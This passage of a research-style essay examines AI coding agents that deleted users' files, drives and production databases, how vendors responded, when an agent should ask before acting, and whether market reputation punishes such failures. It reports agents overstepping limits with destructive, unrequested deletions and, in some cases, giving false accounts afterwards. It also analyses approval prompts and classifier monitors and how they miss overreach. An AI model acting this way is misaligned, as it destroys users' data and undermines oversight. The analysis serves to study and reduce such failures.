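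Users had reported similar losses earlier in the year. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user running GPT-5.4 with full access reported that files vanished from the project, the desktop and several other folders on 7 March. The user called it "another confirmed case" of the same problem. In late April OpenAI released Auto-review, the second agent that checks risky actions. Trębacz and colleagues presented it as a middle way between frequent approval and full access, the setting this user had chosen, but users had to select Auto-review themselves.

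This kind of reviewer can also fail. Vaughan describes a user who lost a whole project in April after the agent treated an unfinished rewrite as complete and Auto-review approved the cleanup. He also reports that on 13 July, during the public complaints, OpenAI had to undo an update that had changed Auto-review's policy. A safeguard made up of a model and its instructions can therefore weaken between versions even if the user changes no settings.

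The losses continued after July. Late in 2026, lasertiger claimed in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that a newer version of Codex running GPT-6 Sol had caused more than $10,000 in damage. This is one customer's account, but the complaint concerns a server's system software rather than a personal folder, so the July repair would probably not have prevented the damage.

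### Approval at Google and Amazon

Google's Antigravity is a code editor with a built-in agent. The AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* records that on 27 November 2025 a user identified as Tassos M. reported losing his whole D: drive while the agent was clearing a project's cache. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* notes that the agent was in Turbo mode, which approves its actions automatically. Tassos couldn't recover the deleted files but had copies of most of them, according to a news report held by the AI Incident Database. He accepted part of the blame for trusting the tool and blamed Google for building it without guardrails against such a deletion.

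In June 2026, Google released Antigravity 2.1.1, which treats certain folders as sensitive and asks the user before opening them, but only if the user has turned on strict mode. Google explained the change in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, in a reply to Erick_Joseph's complaint that its Gemini model would no longer check the user's own code for security problems. The release came almost seven months after Tassos lost the drive, and Google's reply describes it as a set of security fixes, so it may have had nothing to do with that case.

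Users have since reported more losses. *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), a post on the same forum, describes an Antigravity agent wiping a laptop's C: drive on 21 July, a month after version 2.1.1. In the undated *Antigravity Delete My C*, a user says the agent destroyed their data twice, about two months apart and on different computers. The second time, they had only asked it to close some programs. Both posts are users' accounts rather than investigations, and they describe the kind of loss that had made headlines in November.

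Amazon's case differs because the company's own product harmed it. Kiro is the coding agent that Amazon sells through AWS, its cloud computing business. According to Last Week in AWS, Kiro tore down and replaced part of a live system in December 2025, which took Cost Explorer, the service customers use to track their AWS spending, offline in mainland China. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*).

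The public learned of the outage in February 2026 from the Financial Times. Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than intended, which it argued could happen with any tool, and that the outage hadn't prompted a single customer inquiry. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". Yet in the same statement it announced "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review before production access.

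Amazon's account differs from the Financial Times's, but in both, a person set the permissions too wide and an agent then used them. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorization by default. But a senior employee, quoted by The Stack, said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

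Peer review is a demanding safeguard because it takes a second person's time and an engineer in a hurry can't waive it alone. But The Stack noted that Amazon didn't explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. The rule is also internal to Amazon, so a business that buys Kiro gets no new protection from it unless the business adopts a similar rule.

### Losses with no known response

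Anthropic's models were also involved in data losses that drew much less attention than the one at PocketOS. In October 2025, Claude Code deleted a developer's Linux files. Another loss came after a web developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database in July 2026 and let it run commands and fix problems by itself.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells the developer's account. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. One of Prisma's functions needs a disposable database, which it empties before it starts work, and the agent gave it the address of the live database. The site lost all 22 tables, including its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables weren't in the outdated plan that Prisma used to rebuild the rest. The developer restored most of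 the site, a personal project, from backups and other sources.

The agent stopped and immediately told the developer that it had destroyed the database. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, it acknowledged the harm in only 21%, carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, and gave a false account in 11%. An immediate warning helps with recovery, but the developer still needed backups.

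Anthropic is not known to have responded to this loss. Expecting a response is arguably unreasonable, because the developer had given an agent unrestricted access to live data and Anthropic owned neither Prisma nor the database. But much the same argument applied to OpenAI in July, and it still added a block.

### The responses side by side

The table lists the main cases by date. The description of each change starts with the form of caution it belongs to. "None known" means that no public response is known, though the vendor may still have changed a model or a program without announcing it.

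| Date | Agent | Loss | Change | Default or option | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Code | A developer's files on a Linux system | None known | – | – |
| 27 November 2025 | Google Antigravity | A user's D: drive | Asking: confirmation before opening sensitive folders | Option, in strict mode | Almost seven months; link to the loss uncertain |
| December 2025 | Amazon's Kiro | Reported 13-hour outage of one AWS service in one region | Asking: a colleague's review before production access | Mandatory, for Amazon's staff | By February 2026 |
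| 7 March 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Files in a project, on the desktop and elsewhere | None known | – | – |
| 24 April 2026 | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | PocketOS's production database, later recovered | Reversibility: Railway's 48-hour delay. Cursor and Anthropic: none known | Default | Days |
| July 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Almost all files on a Mac; a production database | Restriction: a wider block on deletion commands | On in every mode | Days; repair of the fault reported on 20 August |
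| 21 July 2026 | Google Antigravity | A user's C: drive | None known | – | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | A personal website's database, mostly restored | None known | – | – |

None of these vendors is known to have made its agent ask more questions by default in response. Google made extra questions optional, and Amazon imposed them on its own engineers. The two quickest responses, from Railway and OpenAI, barely affected ordinary work, because few users need a volume deleted immediately or want to force the deletion of their personal folder. Replit's separation of databases had similarly little effect on ordinary work. Vendors under pressure seem to look first for safeguards that don't slow the agent down.

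Such a safeguard isn't always available. The agent that emptied the website's database used a command that developers run routinely, and a vendor couldn't block it for everyone without breaking legitimate work. The remaining protections were a separate database, which was up to the developer to set up, or having the agent ask before it ran the command.

### Severity or publicity?

If severity drives product changes, a vendor should respond to the worst losses regardless of publicity. If publicity drives them, a modest loss that many people hear about should lead to more changes than a disaster reported in a forum few people read. Railway's case is close to a test of these two explanations.

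On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) posted *Postgress volume lost* on Railway's forum, saying they had deleted the wrong volume through the API and lost their production data. They had used the same instruction that Cursor's agent later sent. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the website. The employee didn't mention the off-site "disaster backups" that Railway said, after the PocketOS deletion, it keeps for all customers. An automatic message later marked the thread as solved for inactivity.

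Crane's complaint, by contrast, reached Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April and added the missing delay within days. The vendor, the instruction and the kind of loss were the same in both cases. Publicity is the most likely reason for the different outcomes, but there are other possible reasons. PocketOS's customers were stranded, an agent rather than a person had made the mistake, and this was the second loss in two weeks, which made it harder to dismiss. The employee also referred to a duplicate thread, where Railway may have offered more help.

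OpenAI's record shows a similar pattern. It made no known direct response to losses under full access in March, but it responded within a week to similar losses in July, which people with large followings and then the press had reported. This comparison is less exact, because the July reports involved a new model with a higher measured rate of destructive actions, and several reports close together make a fault easier to find.

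Amazon is the best counterexample. Its statement came a day after the newspaper's report and described the safeguards as already in place, and a company of that size could hardly have introduced mandatory peer review overnight. It had apparently acted on a small, unpublicized outage because its own engineers had to deal with the consequences. Most vendors don't experience their customers' losses so directly. They depend on complaints, which are easy to miss. For example, lasertiger's report about the damaged server is number 59,060 on Codex's GitHub page, which numbers complaints and proposed code changes together.

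Publicity doesn't guarantee a quick response either. The erased D: drive was widely reported, yet the closest known change to Antigravity came almost seven months later and was optional. Railway knew exactly which instruction to delay, but Google had no equally simple fix, because an agent with access to a whole computer can do damage in many ways.

The way cases come to light also explains some of the apparent link between publicity and vendors' changes. Zhong and colleagues took 205 of their 290 reports from GitHub and most of the rest from social media, forums and blogs, so they could count only losses that somebody noticed and wrote about. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but nobody can calculate failure rates from these counts without knowing how many people used each product. Vendors' responses are also reported selectively. Journalists ask what a company has changed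 after a famous failure but rarely after an obscure one, so a fix prompted by an unknown customer's complaint may appear in the release notes without explanation.

Even a data loss that no agent caused can be reported as an agent's failure. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, from the production company's server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) and other articles spread the story abroad within a day, although Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the agent's role as disputed from the start. The loss was real, and the broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from November to 2027. But TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s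 Entire Season*), and its investigation found that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The case therefore isn't an agent failure, and there was no vendor to respond to it.

Limits on liability might explain why severity alone moves a vendor so little. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit their liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such terms, a customer who pays $100 a month could normally claim no more than $1,200, whether the agent deleted a hobby project or an entire company's records. Above that limit, a larger loss generally costs the vendor no more unless other people hear about it. Replit's chief executive did promise Lemkin a refund, but as a gesture of goodwill.

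## When a question is worth the interruption

A well-calibrated agent decides whether to ask a question by weighing the harm it would prevent against the disruption to the user. How much harm it prevents depends partly on how closely the user reads it, and users read less closely the more questions an agent asks.

### The asking rule

Suppose an agent is about to take an action. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that the user catches the error when asked, and *c* the cost of the interruption. If the agent proceeds without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the user stops a share *d* of the wrong actions, and the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The user also pays *c*, whether or not anything was wrong. The agent should therefore ask when

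*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an interruption costs $1 and the user catches 90% of errors when asked. A deletion has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong, and a wrong one costs $20,000, so asking about it prevents an expected $9 of harm. A file edit has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, but a wrong one costs only $5 to fix, so asking about it prevents an expected 4.5 cents of harm. The agent should ask only about the deletion, even though the edit is twenty times more likely to be wrong.

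If approval fatigue cuts *d* from 0.9 to 0.1, the deletion question prevents only $1 of expected harm, so it just breaks even. An agent's questions therefore affect each other's value. If the agent asks about fifty file edits before it reaches the deletion, it spends $50 of the user's time to prevent $2.25 of harm. If those fifty questions caused the fatigue, they also reduced the value of the deletion question from $9 to $1.

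Users sometimes refuse an action they should have allowed, which the formula doesn't account for. Where a wrong refusal has serious consequences, a question has to prevent more harm to be worth asking.

### How often people catch a mistake

According to Anthropic, approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The company's usual evidence is the share of permission prompts that users approve, which it put at 93% in spring 2026 and 97% in August. That share alone is weak evidence about *d*, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.95% of actions if one in 2,000 were wrong.

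A comparison within the August data is more informative. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. So users don't approve everything they're shown. Some of the gap must come from plans giving people more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

A direct way to measure *d* is to plant an error and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. In the invented example, the deletion question would be worth $1.70 at the 17% rate and 50 cents at the 5% rate. The decline is consistent with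 approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain why about five in six testers didn't refuse the command even early in a session.

These testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they worked in an environment built for the study and had no data of their own to lose. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify a default under which the agent asks less often.

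People did much better in an experiment with shorter sessions and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of these. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts concerned something nobody had asked for. Some of the unrequested actions that participants allowed were mild. For example, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. The same group refused about 6% of the actions that the task required.

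Yan's experiment also gives a rough figure for *c*. Answering 18 prompts took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds each. For someone whose time is worth $100 an hour, that is 22 cents. At that price, the deletion question is worth asking even if the user catches only 5% of errors, while the file-edit question isn't worth asking even if the user catches all of them.

The eight-second figure leaves out the time it takes to get back to interrupted work. It also doesn't apply if the user has gone home and the agent can't set the risky step aside and work on something else. A question that is worth asking during the workday can therefore cause too long a delay at night.

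### What developers do with approval prompts

Two surveys from autumn 2026 asked developers how they handle these prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

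In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is right, *d* is highest where *L* is highest, which would make a question about a deletion more valuable than the average prompt. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. Both findings can be true, because developers may well study a deletion request if they notice it, but they won't notice it once they have stopped reading.

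Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful about approving their agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. One likely reason is that code stays in the project, where a reviewer can find it, while a command may delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

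Hearing about failures doesn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness makes anyone careless, but it is evidence against the hope that publicized data losses will make users read their prompts.

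Experienced Claude Code users turn on full auto-approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted it in 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. That can work well when an agent drifts toward a bad design over twenty minutes, but it helps little against a fast mistake, such as the request that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

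Even a fresh and attentive user could not judge some prompts. Zhong and colleagues judged that weak user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the script could do anything. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. A prompt that showed what the command would delete and whether it could be restored might raise *d* without changing the number of questions.

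### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent can ask too rarely or too often. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) built MANDATE, a taxonomy of agent failures, from 163,487 Reddit posts. The taxonomy distinguishes under-escalation, in which an agent takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, from over-escalation, in which it asks when it should have carried on. Their classifier extracted 6,623 failures from the posts, of which 276 were under-escalation and 81 were over-escalation.

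Complaints about missing questions thus outnumbered complaints about needless ones by more than three to one. That doesn't establish that agents ask too seldom, because somebody who has lost a database has a much stronger reason to post than somebody who has clicked through a pointless prompt. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users about the same categories of failure, and found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported a category and how many participants had experienced it.

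The two categories are still useful for judging a vendor's figures, because a vendor can eliminate over-escalation with an agent that never asks, or under-escalation with one that asks about everything. Fewer prompts are an improvement only if the benefit of the interruptions saved outweighs the harm from any additional missed questions.

What developers want is close to the asking rule. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, where *L* is high, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, where *p* is high. But how much independence developers gave their agents depended far more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. A single fixed threshold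 would therefore annoy some users and give others too little protection.

Agents already vary how often they ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Most of these stops had little to do with danger. The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them and sought approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

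### Why vendors turned to sandboxes and classifiers

If people catch few errors and dislike the questions, a vendor can try to make most questions unnecessary. A sandbox does this by reducing *L*. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code's sandbox replaces the prompt for each command with limits set in advance. When the worst mistake possible within those limits is damaging a file that the developer can restore from version control, almost no question about work inside the sandbox is worth a dollar.

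The savings depend on what the sandbox lets the agent reach. Anthropic notes that every new tool or service needs its own configuration, and that any task that needs the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation. If a developer connects a sandboxed agent to the live database, the most expensive mistakes become possible again, and the sandbox has removed the prompts that might have caught them.

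A classifier can replace the user as reviewer and check many more actions, because each decision costs very little and it doesn't tire. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project freely, but shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

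The review has two stages. A quick first check errs toward blocking, and a slower second check reasons about whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests in March 2026, the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. In exchange, Anthropic accepted a rise in the share of overreaching actions that got through, from 6.6% to the 17% already mentioned. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route, and the program brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

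Anthropic ran the classifier on the same planted commands that its 1,053 testers had seen, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed. At those rates, having a person review the commands the classifier allows would add very little protection. In the invented example, the classifier would reduce the deletion's expected loss from $10 to $1.10. A user as inattentive as the testers would reduce it by only about six cents more, and the interruption would cost $1. The software blogger Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

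Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as serious as damage to production, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users picked their own mode and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

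The main products now have different default reviewers for risky actions. Claude Code uses the classifier, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on individual and team plans. Codex still relied on the user at the end of August, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), and OpenAI offers the Auto-review agent as an option.

### Can an agent tell when it is likely to be wrong?

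The asking rule needs a value for *p*, but there is a serious objection to using a model's estimate. An agent wouldn't take an action it had classified as a mistake, so the disasters come from actions it classified as correct. Its estimate of *p* is therefore likely to be lowest when a question is most needed.

Tests of the automatic reviewers support the objection. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as canceling jobs and clearing out old files. The agents sometimes proposed actions on things the user had no right to touch. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of these actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The reviewers also blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions, and Yang and colleagues found no significant evidence that any of the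 three could tell legitimate actions from unauthorized ones.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, because the two studies tested different kinds of error. Anthropic planted obviously dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues studied ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets, and the agent also proposed deleting a colleague's files. Many real losses resemble this second kind, including the production volume that Cursor's agent deleted while working on a test environment.

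A more capable reviewer didn't reliably help, because only the user had the missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, such as that only the user's own files were in scope, the share of those 132 actions that reviewers approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

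This is a reason to ask early. A question such as "whose files may I delete?" interrupts the user once, at the start, and lowers *p* for every later deletion. The user is also more likely to be present and attentive then, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with questions at that stage.

But Yang and colleagues took their limits from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would have to set their own. Yan's experiment suggests that many would put this off. One group of participants could set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data before the simulated day began. For 114 of the 140 rules they chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Overall, the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people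 who decided on each action individually.

The best reply to the objection is that an agent often doesn't need a good estimate of *p*. The rule is equivalent to asking when *p* exceeds *c* / (*d* × *L*). For the invented deletion, that threshold is 1 in 18,000. The agent doesn't have to know whether the chance of a mistake is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200, because it should ask in both cases. For the file edit, the threshold is 22%, and an agent with that much doubt has probably noticed it. The agent does need to recognize a large and permanent loss, but this is usually easier than estimating *p* because it depends on what the command does rather than on what the user wanted.

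The record of Claude Code's classifier supports this. When Anthropic examined the overreaching actions that the classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had correctly identified the danger but had treated something the user said, such as "clean up the PR", as permission for a destructive step the user had never mentioned. A reviewer could instead ask the user for consent whenever it identified such a danger. These questions might be rare if the agent asked only about irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that these made up only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API, although Claude did the labeling and couldn't always see what happened afterwards.

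It can be hard to recognize which actions are irreversible. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences, and it would have missed 14% of the tools that a ban on a given type of action should have stopped. The consequences can also depend on facts that the command doesn't show. GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to clear a temporary folder, which is normally harmless, when it erased users' personal files. At Railway, a deletion could be undone if it was made on the website but not if it was made through the API.

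An agent can look up some of these facts without asking anyone. Anthropic's classifier now receives the state of a project's version control before it evaluates a command that could discard unsaved work. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which have the limits already stated, reviewers missed 9% of out-of-scope actions when they saw only the request and the commands. They missed 1% when they also saw the output of earlier commands and the current details of each target, such as its owner. If an agent has checked and still can't establish that a deletion is recoverable, it can assume that the loss would be permanent and ask. In the PocketOS case, the agent would have asked one question about deleting a volume, during a job that was supposed to affect only the test environment.

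## Whether users punish errors enough to change vendors

The argument that market discipline makes vendors cautious is strong on its face. If the agent had asked before the deletion, PocketOS would not have spent a day rebuilding its customers' bookings, so a vendor whose agent asks should win customers from one whose agent doesn't. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would rarely interrupt anyone. A customer who has lost a database can tell millions of people the same evening, and can usually buy a rival agent built on a similar model. Business customers have the most to lose and the most money to take elsewhere. If each customer is worth years of payments, losing even a few percent of them can cost a vendor more than it earned by making its agent ask less.

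The argument fails if users don't notice the damage, blame themselves or stay with the vendor anyway. It also fails if autonomy earns the vendor more than failures cost it, or if the vendor could satisfy its customers with something cheaper than having the agent ask.

### What a reputation is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyzed when reputation is enough to make a seller deliver a promised quality that buyers can't check before they pay. They assumed that if the seller cheats one customer, all the others find out by the next period and never buy from it again. Even then, the seller will cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because the future sales it loses would have brought in no profit. The seller keeps its promise only if the price leaves a steady profit whose present value exceeds the one-time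 gain from cheating.

In real markets, some cheating goes undiscovered and some customers stay. A simple version of the model allows for both. Let *G* be what a vendor gains by cutting care, *q* the chance that customers catch it, *s* the share of customers who then leave, and *V* the profit the vendor expects from all its customers' future purchases. Care pays when

*G* < *q* × *s* × *V*

Suppose a hypothetical vendor in a market that has stopped growing has 100,000 customers, each worth $1,000 in future profit, so *V* is $100 million. Taking less care would gain it $1.5 million. There is a 20% chance of a failure that customers hear about and trace to the vendor, in which case 10% of them would leave. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $2 million, so the vendor does better by staying careful.

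Now suppose the market is growing fast, and another 100,000 people will choose this vendor in the coming year. An agent that asks less often would attract 5,000 more, worth $5 million, which raises *G* to $6.5 million. If the newcomers never hear about the failure, the expected loss is still $2 million, so cutting care is profitable. If they do hear and 10% of them stay away too, the expected loss doubles to $4 million, which is still less than *G*. Taking care would be more profitable only if more than 22.5% of the newcomers stayed away.

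Growth gives the vendor more future customers to lose, but it also raises the reward for an agent that makes a good first impression. Which effect is stronger depends on what new customers know. Klein and Leffler noted that a steady supply of uninformed new customers makes cheating more profitable, and that buyers would then have to pay a higher price to keep sellers honest.

Slow discovery has the same effect. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how far the price of a good product must exceed its cost to keep the seller from letting quality slip. When buyers discover the quality after one period, this premium is the interest rate for that period times the extra cost of quality. Say a careful service costs $80 a month to provide, a careless one costs $60, and interest is 1% a month. The premium is then 1% of $20, or 20 cents. If buyers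 need two years to find out, Shapiro's formula gives a premium of about $5.40. If they have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding out each month, the premium is $10.

Shapiro gave safety features as an example of a quality that buyers have trouble detecting even after purchase. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), treats the price premium for high quality as a return on the seller's earlier investment in its reputation. But an AI agent vendor that sells close to cost to win market share has little current profit at stake, so it will protect its reputation only if it expects to earn well from it later.

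In the models, reputation can still reward quality when buyers are poorly informed. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after using the product. Better sellers still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But reputation rewards a seller only after a delay. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that sellers who choose their quality once and for all therefore choose lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed.

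### What users notice

Deleted data is the easiest kind of failure to notice. Zhong and colleagues found that users saw the harm immediately in most of the cases where the timing could be determined, but their collection can't include failures that nobody discovered.

Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 experienced users to rate 23 categories of agent failure by how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Users tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Taking a risky step without asking was among the failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice.

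That result makes sense, because most risky steps turn out fine. If an agent deletes a storage volume without asking and the volume happens to be empty, the user sees only a finished job. The agent has made the same error of judgment as the one that destroyed PocketOS's data, but its vendor faces no penalty. Users punish only the small share of careless actions that turn out badly.

Serious losses are also rare for any one customer. Suppose one customer in 100,000 loses a database each month. The invented vendor, with its 100,000 customers, would cause about one loss a month, but each customer would on average go more than 8,000 years before losing a database. Almost nobody would learn about the danger from experience, so the vendor's chance of being caught would depend on whether the few victims had an audience, as Lemkin and Crane did.

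A large vendor's size is a disadvantage when its agents fail. Klein and Leffler pointed out that the bigger a firm is, the more likely a buyer's friends and family have also bought from it, so bad news spreads faster among its customers. A small vendor with the same failure rate as a large one could go years without a publicized loss.

### Who gets the blame

In September 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds and then apologized. TechRadar's report, Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*, summed up the reaction as "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", using slang for taking a foolish risk and suffering the obvious result. Readers of Tom's Hardware responded similarly to the PocketOS deletion. One asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete volumes, and another asked why the company had used an agent near live data at all.

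Commenters aren't a representative sample of buyers. But if onlookers conclude that the victim was careless, they have no reason to avoid the vendor, because they can expect to be more careful themselves. Vendors encourage this conclusion when they say, as OpenAI and Amazon did, that somebody had turned off a protection or granted too much access. This is often true, but it also means that a vendor can profit from a risky but popular setting and share the blame with the users who choose it.

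Crane anticipated this defense. He stressed that PocketOS was paying for the most capable model available and had written explicit safety rules, so nobody could say he should have bought something better. He called the deletion "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure" and left Anthropic's responsibility for the model to a later post. Although he was certain that the vendors were at fault, he had to divide the blame between at least two of them, and each could reasonably reply that the other could have prevented the loss.

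Markets seem able to distinguish a company's own failures from bad luck when somebody establishes the cause. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that airlines' share prices fell significantly after crashes that were the airline's fault, such as those caused by pilot error, but not after other crashes. Part of the loss reflected higher insurance costs rather than passengers' reactions.

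Blame is easier to assign for a plane crash than for an agent's error. Official investigators examine the wreckage and publish a cause, while someone harmed by an agent usually has a log of commands and the agent's own explanation, which may be invented. An airline is also responsible for its pilots, but when a Cursor agent running an Anthropic model deletes data held by Railway, it is much less clear which company is responsible.

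If buyers can't tell which vendor was responsible for a failure, it may hurt all vendors. Klein and Leffler observed that a firm whose output buyers can't identify bears only part of the cost of its own poor quality, because the whole industry loses sales. A careful vendor then loses sales because of its rivals' mistakes and gets little credit for avoiding its own.

### What recalls show about lost business

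Studies of product recalls offer a way to estimate the financial cost of a damaged reputation. Researchers compare the change in a company's share price around the recall announcement with the change they would expect given the rest of the market. The difference estimates how much investors think the recall will cost the company.

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) applied this method to recalls of cars and drugs. Shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recalls, which suggested that investors also expected lost sales, lawsuits or both. Competitors' shareholders lost money too, although competitors should have gained if buyers had simply moved to other brands.

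Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the finding for cars in their own *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* and found little significant evidence of losses for either manufacturers or their competitors. A much larger study, *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, covered 1,460 recalls that US agencies announced between 1990 and 2014. Share prices fell significantly around the announcements, by amounts that varied between industries. Rivals made short-lived gains, which fits the idea that some business moves to competitors.

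Even a notorious recall may do a company little measurable harm. The toy company Mattel recalled products in 2007, when lead in toys was a major public concern. NERA, an economics consultancy, estimated that the effect on Mattel's value was not statistically different from zero. This doesn't prove that customers were indifferent, because a real loss could be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in the share price.

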